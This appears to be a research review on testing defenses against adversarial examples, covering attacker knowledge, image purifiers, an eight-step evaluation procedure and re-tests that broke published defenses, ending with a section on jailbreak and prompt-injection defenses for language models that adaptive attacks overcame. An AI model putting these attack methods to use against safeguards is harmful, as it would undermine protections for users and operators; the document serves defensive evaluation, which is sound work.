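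The sample also has a gap, because a system that flags only uncertain cases would miss pages on which the classifier is confidently wrong. An attacker can produce such pages by using Carlini and Wagner's attack with a high confidence setting. The study is therefore good evidence that crude attacks are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

More importantly, these attackers don't resemble the oblivious attacker, who has the classifier's parameters but doesn't know there is a defense. A phisher who blurs a logo is trying to get past a program that recognizes logos, so they know or suspect that a detector exists but don't have its parameters. Evidence that real attackers don't compute gradients is a reason to doubt the white-box threat model, but it gives little support to the oblivious one.

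Attackers can also do well without gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams had to change the code of ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors, without changing how the pages looked. The teams could see only the probability that each detector returned. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners had planned to build copies of the detectors but decided that this would take too many queries. They relied on their knowledge of web pages instead and needed 320 queries.

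*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who would be easier to automate because they use random trial and error instead of the gradient, much like the query attacks on keyed classifiers. If this search runs on the complete system, it accounts for the defense even if the attacker has never heard of it.

Little direct evidence seems to have appeared since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intruders in computer networks, still cites Apruzzese and others as observing that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. It calls simple, blind changes to network traffic the most practical attacks because they require no model and no queries.

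Apruzzese and colleagues see a use for testing against unaware attackers. They praise the developers of FlowLens, a system that uses network traffic to identify which websites people visit, for testing it first against attackers who didn't know about it and then against attackers who knew more. They consider the easier attacks more likely in practice because more people can carry them out. But those people may be more skilled next year, so nobody knows how long the result of the easier test will hold.

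### Raising the price of an attack

No defense is perfect, so security engineers often aim to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore argue that a defense has value even if it only works against attackers with limited knowledge, since these attackers are more common. Someone who has to learn about a purifier, obtain a copy and attack through it may look for an easier target.

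How much extra work an attacker needs to do depends on the defense. Getting around MagNet took 32 more autoencoders, but the CIFAR-10 version has only about 250 parameters, so training them takes very little compute. Breaking HGD required no new method, and Athalye and Carlini published the code for their attacks on both HGD and Pixel Deflection, so later attackers only had to download it.

Diffusion purifiers take more computation to attack. In Lin and colleagues' tests, cleaning one web-shop page with Divide-and-Conquer took about a second on a data-centre graphics chip. An attack with 60 steps and two noise draws per step needs 120 runs, or about two minutes, plus the time to compute gradients. It could take less, because the attacker only needs to purify the part of the page with the altered photo. The original 200-step version takes 46 seconds per run, so the same attack would take an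 hour and a half. But the defender would then also spend 46 seconds on every normal page, while the attacker runs the attack once per photo and can try the faster version as a stand-in.

The defender also pays in accuracy. MagNet lowered accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images by 3.8 points and raised it by 93.7 points under an oblivious Carlini and Wagner attack. If every mistake is equally bad, MagNet prevents more mistakes than it causes only if at least

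$$\frac{3.8}{3.8 + 93.7} \approx 3.9\%$$

of all images are attacks. The threshold is lower if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it usually would. Against aware attackers, who got nearly every image past MagNet, there is no useful threshold.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that many threats don't justify using a robust model, because attacks are unlikely or because measures outside machine learning work better. It also describes cases in which a robust model is necessary. The argument sometimes supports accepting a weak defense, but it can equally support using no purifier at all.

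### Several layers

A defense that fails against some attackers can still be useful if another layer stops them. In the slides for PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues compare their approach to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Secret weights prevent white-box attacks, query monitoring stops attackers who repeatedly probe the system, and PubDef handles attack images made using public models.

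They tested part of this on CIFAR-10. An attack with 1,000 queries lowered PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the input, a published defense against such attacks, raised accuracy under the attack to 79.8%. But the noise also lowered accuracy on normal images from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removed most of PubDef's advantage over adversarial training, which had 85.0% with the same noise.

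Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several different layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. A classifier examines the content only after these checks. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them. One author worked at Meta, which was evidently willing to publish this outline, so the filter's strength can't depend much on spammers not knowing that it exists.

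Such layers reduce the number of attacks that get past a purifier. Suppose account checks stop 80% of attackers, whatever image they upload. Divide-and-Conquer lets through 12.5% of oblivious attacks and 42.5% of aware ones. If the two layers work independently, 2.5% of oblivious attacks and 8.5% of aware attacks succeed overall.

The purifier and the account checks are unlikely to fail independently, though, because someone who takes the trouble to attack through a purifier is probably also better than average at faking an account. A second purifier helps even less, because an attacker who knows about both can compute the gradient through them. Account checks are a better addition because no change to the pixels will get past them.

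### When some attackers know and others don't

In practice, a system may face both kinds of attacker. If a fraction $q$ of attacks comes from aware attackers, the expected accuracy under attack is

$$A(q) = (1-q)\,A_{\text{oblivious}} + q\,A_{\text{aware}}$$

If half the attacks on the shopping agent came from aware attackers, JPEG compression would keep $0.5 \times 40.0 + 0.5 \times 8.3 \approx 24.2\%$ accuracy, and Divide-and-Conquer would keep $0.5 \times 87.5 + 0.5 \times 57.5 = 72.5\%$.

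| Share of aware attacks, $q$ | JPEG, quality 60 (%) | Divide-and-Conquer (%) | Divide-and-Conquer, stronger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 87.5 | 89.2 |
| 0.1 | 36.8 | 84.5 | 88.4 |
| 0.5 | 24.2 | 72.5 | 85.0 |
| 0.9 | 11.5 | 60.5 | 81.6 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 57.5 | 80.8 |

For each additional tenth of attacks that are aware of the defense, JPEG loses 3.2 points and Divide-and-Conquer loses 3.0, but the stronger setting loses only 0.8. A developer who has no idea what $q$ is should probably prefer the stronger setting, even though it makes slightly more mistakes on normal pages. All these figures are still upper bounds.

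A developer can use the same formula to choose between two versions of a defense. For the purifier PurSAMERE, a search radius of 2 was 3.7 points better than a radius of 3 against oblivious attackers and 20.9 points worse against white-box ones. The smaller radius is better under attack only if $q$ is below 15%. So oblivious accuracy can matter to a developer, but only if they also know the accuracy against aware attackers and have some estimate of $q$.

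The fraction $q$ is easy to underestimate because it is a fraction of attacks, not of attackers. If one attacker in ten is aware of the defense and sends ten times as many images as each of the others, that attacker makes 10 of every 19 attacks, so $q$ is 53%.

$q$ also changes over time. Once a defense is published, attackers can learn that it exists and often get the code. If it is widely deployed, it becomes worth someone's time to study, and many people see attacks fail for no visible reason. Attackers also share tools. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who says that the real cost is in building a tool that produces varied attacks, not in computing an adversarial example. Once somebody has built a tool that accounts for a purifier, its users carry out aware attacks even if they have never heard of the purifier.

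Selection can raise $q$ even if no attacker learns anything. Suppose 10% of the attackers on a shop protected by Divide-and-Conquer are aware, each attacker tries once per round, and those who fail give up. Aware attackers succeed 42.5% of the time and oblivious ones 12.5%, so the aware share rises to 27% after one round, 56% after two and 81% after three. Expected accuracy falls from 84.5% to 63.1%. The aware share rises faster when a defense stops a much larger fraction of oblivious attackers than of aware ones. With JPEG, it would reach only 28% after three rounds, because most oblivious attackers succeed and stay.

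Some real attackers keep trying after one failure, and newcomers who know nothing about the defense would keep $q$ below 100%. $q$ could stay low for a long time if the defense is private, few people have a reason to attack it, and a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues mention systems that check people's identity, where an attacker may get caught at the first failure and never get to learn from it.

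## How should a defense that relies on secrecy be tested, and do papers do it?

A developer who weighs aware attackers against unaware ones needs to measure accuracy against each, and accuracy against aware attackers is easy to mismeasure. The usual guide to measuring it, by Carlini and colleagues, covers only white-box tests, where the attacker knows the whole system. A defense that relies on a secret also needs a test in which the attacker knows everything except that secret. Testers can simulate this attacker by training their own copies of the defense, as Carlini and Wagner did to defeat MagNet.

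### A procedure in eight steps

Most of the following steps adapt advice from the guide. The use of separate copies comes from Carlini and Wagner's attacks.

1. State exactly what is secret. It could be a set of trained parameters, a key, the training data or a random choice. Also state whether the attacker can send queries, and whether the answers contain scores or only labels. The secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract with queries.
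2. Give the evaluator everything else, including the code, the settings and the rule that determines each threshold. If the code is missing, evaluators can spend most of their time rebuilding the defense. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing one set of defenses as they did testing them.
3. Train independent copies of the secret part, with new random starting parameters or new keys. If the training data are secret, train the copies on separate data of the same kind. Build each attack on several copies at once and keep one copy back to test it on. Add more copies until this stops improving the attack.
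4. Attack the whole pipeline. An adversarial image has to get past every detector and still get the wrong label after purification, so the attack's loss must cover all of these components. If the attacker can send queries, include an attack that uses only the system's answers, since such attacks beat early keyed classifiers without the key.
5. Average over random choices. First fix the random choice and check that the attack works, because an attack that fails even then probably has a fault. Then turn the randomness back on, average the gradient over several draws, and test the finished images on new draws.
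6. Check that the attack isn't failing for technical reasons. Doubling the number of steps shouldn't lower accuracy any further, and a larger distortion budget should never raise it. With no limit on distortion, the attacker can replace the image with a real photograph of something else, so accuracy should fall to about zero.
7. Score each image on the attack that works best against it.
8. Report oblivious, grey-box and white-box results side by side, along with accuracy on normal images. Check that more knowledge never makes the attack weaker. A better-informed attacker can always ignore what they know, so a weaker result means that the attack is faulty.

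MagNet's original results fail the budget check in step 6 because its detectors caught the extra distortion. An attacker who accounted for the detectors would have used only as much of the budget as helped the attack.

Steps 5 and 7 together give a formula. Let $a(x)$ be the image that attack $a$ builds from image $x$, and let $c_r$ be 1 if the system handles that image correctly under random choice $r$ and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ test images,

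$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_r\big[c_r(a(x))\big]$$

The tester averages over the defender's random choices before picking the worst attack, because an attacker can choose the attack but not those random choices.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following any checklist blindly. They expect that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy every item on theirs, and note that some of the strongest defenses miss at least one.

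### The steps applied to an invented detector

Suppose a company uses a public image classifier and trains two detectors to put in front of it. Each detector gives an image a score from 0 to 10 and rejects it if the score is above 5. The company picks one of the two detectors at random for each image.

The company states that the detectors' parameters and its 20,000 private training photographs are secret. Attackers can't send queries. For the test, the company trains its two detectors on 10,000 of the photographs and gives the evaluator the other 10,000, along with the code. The evaluator trains eight detectors of their own.

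The evaluator starts with two oblivious attacks, A and B, built using only the classifier. The table shows the share of random choices for which the system handled each of four images correctly. A value of 0.5 means the image got past one of the company's two detectors and was mislabeled.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
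| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 62.5% | 87.5% | 50% |

Reporting the two attacks separately would suggest accuracy is at least 62.5%, but an attacker who can try both on every image brings it down to 50%. If a failed attempt would get the attacker caught, this scoring is too harsh, and the evaluator should instead use their own copies to choose one attack for each image and score only that one.

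In the full test, the evaluator now runs a grey-box attack that searches for images that all eight homemade detectors accept and the classifier mislabels. For the white-box attack, the evaluator takes code written for a different detector and runs it on the company's real detectors. The last column includes every attack available to less-informed attackers.

| Attacker | Accuracy under the best single new attack (%) | Accuracy under the worst attack for each image (%) |
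|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 84 | 80 |
| Grey-box | 44 | 40 |
| White-box, borrowed attack | 55 | 38 |
| White-box, corrected attack | 27 | 25 |

The borrowed attack left accuracy at 55%, although an attacker with less information had already reduced it to 44%. This problem doesn't show in the last column, because adding attacks cannot raise the worst-case figure, so the evaluator also has to compare the new attacks on their own.

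The flaw in the borrowed attack is the loss it minimizes, which is the detector's score minus the wrong label's lead over the right one. An image with a lead of 10 and a detector score of 6 has a loss of 6 − 10 = −4, while an image with a lead of 1 and a score of 4 has a loss of 4 − 1 = 3. The attack therefore selects the first image, which the detector rejects, over the second, which fools both the classifier and the detector.

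The corrected loss gives no credit for a lead above 1 and counts only the part of the detector's score above 5. The first image now has a loss of 1 − 1 = 0 and the second has 0 − 1 = −1, so the attack prefers the image that works. (Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet used a loss of this kind.)

The company can claim 40% accuracy as long as its parameters and photographs stay secret, and a leak would lower that by another 15 points. The 80% figure holds only while attackers don't suspect there is a detector.

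The company also needs to report how often the detectors reject normal images. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. If there are 100 normal inputs for every attack, about half of its alarms are false.

### Thirteen defenses that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

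The share of defense papers that tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues also re-examined thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences and found a stronger attack against every one.

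All thirteen defenses claimed white-box robustness, so their developers had no secret to model and didn't need the copies. Almost all of the original papers included adaptive attacks. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of most of the defended classifiers to that of a baseline model. They used only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They contacted every team. One didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

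Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't estimate how often defenses fail in general. But they chose the defenses before attacking them and left none out afterwards, so the result is strong evidence that including an adaptive attack doesn't make a paper's robustness figure reliable, even if the paper has passed peer review.

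An attack described as adaptive can still be too weak for several reasons. Researchers often reuse an attack that beat an earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one. Some attacks also leave out part of the defense. Tramèr and colleagues link seven of the thirteen cases to the advice to attack the full defense, or something close to it. They link five to inconsistent losses, the fault in the invented example above. An attack that uses such a loss can fail even if the search finds the best possible value, so running the search for longer doesn't help.

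The search method can also be wrong for the defense. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. With $k = 1$, outputs of 5.0 and 4.9 become 5.0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 5.1, they become 0 and 5.1. The network's output jumps so often that its gradient poorly predicts the output even a short distance away. Attacks that follow the gradient therefore miss adversarial examples that an attack using only the output scores can sometimes find.

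Weak attacks can also make a defense worse. Many developers combine their defense with adversarial training and expect the combination to be stronger than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself. If the attack used in training rarely finds adversarial examples, the classifier doesn't learn to resist them.

### Nine defenses that adjust to each image

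Two years later, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defenses that run an optimization for every image they receive. Some change the image and others change the classifier. "Adaptive" in the title describes the defenses, not the attacks. The attacker knew everything about each defense except the state of its random number generator.

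The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The budget is 8/255 per pixel, except for the defense that corrects inner layers, where it is 2/255. The last column shows how many times longer the defended system takes to classify an image.

| How the defense works | Original paper | Re-test | Classifier without the defense | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, then denoises repeatedly | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
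| Makes altered copies of the image agree | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Corrects the classifier's inner layers | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Purifies in a single gradient step | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Raises the classifier's confidence | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Restores natural image structure | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
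| Adds a differential-equation layer | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Purifies with the help of a detector | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |

(For the defense that corrects inner layers, the table in Croce and colleagues lists 34.5% as the reported figure, but their text gives 50% and explains that 34.5% is what they measured when they repeated the original test.)

Only the repeated denoiser improved its classifier by much, and its 33.7% is still far below what several classifiers in the table achieve with no extra defense. The last four defenses made their classifiers slightly less robust. Some of these losses are only one or two points and may not mean much, but they rule out the gains that the original papers reported.

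The repeated denoiser's original evaluation used an attack that took the purifier into account and averaged over the random noise. However, the attack used BPDA to approximate the gradient, which was unnecessary because the purifier is differentiable. Croce and colleagues used the real gradient, averaged over 200 noise draws at each step, and accuracy fell from 69.7% to 33.7%.

The comparison in step 8 would have exposed flaws in two of the other results. The purifier with a detector was evaluated with an adaptive attack whose loss was a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's output, but this attack did no better than attacks on the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues attacked the full system with a different method and reduced accuracy to 43.8%, compared with 56.0% for adversarial images built against the classifier alone.

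The defense that raises the classifier's confidence is an even clearer case. It changes the image to increase confidence in whatever label the classifier already ranks highest. This almost never changes the label, so the defense can't correct a mistake and can only disrupt attacks that rely on the confidence scores. Its developers noted that adversarial images built on the bare classifier get around it, but the 79.2% accuracy figure excludes such attacks. Croce and colleagues used them to reduce accuracy to 63.7%, so an oblivious attacker lowered accuracy by over 15 points more than the attackers in the original test.

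Even an oblivious test can overstate a defense's robustness. By default, the standard AutoAttack software returns the original image when it fails to fool the classifier. If that classifier is already fairly robust, most of the images passed on to the defended system are unchanged. For the defense with the differential-equation layer, this kind of transfer test gave 60.9% accuracy. Croce and colleagues passed on the strongest images they could build, including those that hadn't fooled the classifier alone, and got 52.2%.

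### How often do papers still use unsuitable tests?

There doesn't seem to be a recent count of how many papers on image defenses would pass all eight steps. The most careful related count is by Arp and colleagues, who reviewed 30 papers published over ten years at the four top security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. More than half of the papers had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate, meaning they didn't properly consider attacks on the machine learning itself.

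These papers used machine learning to detect malware, network intrusions and similar threats, and most didn't propose defenses against adversarial examples. Arp and colleagues selected them as representative examples, not at random, so the count doesn't measure how often papers on purifiers test them badly. It does show that the problem extends to security researchers, who are used to thinking about attackers. Arp and colleagues advise assuming an adaptive attacker in most cases and using white-box attacks where possible.

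Publishing incentives may be part of the reason. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that an attack paper often needs to show only one new failure, while a defense paper has to show that its defense survives adaptive attacks, which is much harder. The AI security surveys it analysed cited an average of 42 attack papers and 29 defense papers. But attack papers don't necessarily test published defenses. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

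Some papers still report only non-adaptive results. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies purifiers that remove the protective noise artists add to their images to stop AI systems from editing them. In an appendix, the researchers tested their purifier, EditorClean, as a defense for an ImageNet classifier. They ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone with a budget of 4/255, without computing gradients through the purifier, and then purified the resulting images.

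| Purifier | Normal images (%) | Attacked images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| DiffPure | 64.4 | 63.2 |
| EditorClean | 69.0 | 65.6 |

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this test is non-adaptive, and it is a side experiment in a paper about something else. But they conclude that EditorClean "substantially" restores robustness, which the results can't establish for an attacker who knows about the defense. The attack lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points with DiffPure and 3.4 with EditorClean, so the last column mostly measures how much each purifier damages normal images. The test is also weak for an oblivious attacker because, as Croce and colleagues point out, AutoAttack isn't designed to produce images that are misclassified by a large margin, and images with a small margin transfer poorly.

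Other purifier papers from 2026 are more careful. *NADD* reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that combines BPDA with averaging over noise draws, and beats an earlier purifier by almost three points. This attack accounts for the purifier, but the same combination overstated the repeated denoiser's accuracy by 36 points, so a three-point lead under it is weak evidence that one purifier is more robust than another.

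Lin and colleagues come closest to the full procedure in their tests of purifiers for a shopping agent. They report oblivious and aware attackers side by side, score each page on its worst attack, run the attack longer to see whether it has converged, and check that accuracy doesn't rise with the distortion budget. The purifiers' only secret is fresh random noise, so they don't need a separate grey-box test.

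They also make comparisons between purifiers fairer. A purifier can often become more robust by altering images more, but this lowers accuracy on normal images. Lin and colleagues therefore compared each diffusion purifier with simple methods, such as JPEG compression, at settings that reduced accuracy on normal pages no more than the purifier did. They then repeated the oblivious test on 273 new pages. Divide-and-Conquer kept 83.2% accuracy, compared with at most 44.0% for the simple methods, and these results were close to the original ones.

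### Language-model defenses

Developers of language models face a similar testing problem with two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for somebody else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that most defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections were no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks. Many papers reused a fixed set of old attacks, which is much like testing an image defense only on adversarial images built for the undefended classifier. Nasr and colleagues thought testing was in a worse state than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

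Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses and overcame all of them, fully or substantially. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defenses, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues caution that the numbers aren't comparable across defenses, because they followed each paper's own evaluation method. They also allowed attackers a lot of computing power, so the results show that the defenses can be beaten, but not how little computation that would take.

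*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026) reports a smaller gap. He, Wang and colleagues tested several existing defenses on two models and recorded the success rate of the best attack on each defense. On Qwen3-4B, that rate averaged 21.7% across defenses with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher with adaptive attacks.

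These increases don't measure the effect of adaptation alone. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computation, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they describe as a "vulnerable subset". If those cases were easier to attack, some of the increase comes from the choice of cases. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 would show how much.

Their own defense, RETA, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, averaging 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. Adaptive attacks are a better test than a fixed collection of attacks, but the developers ran this test themselves, and most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined had also passed their own developers' adaptive tests.
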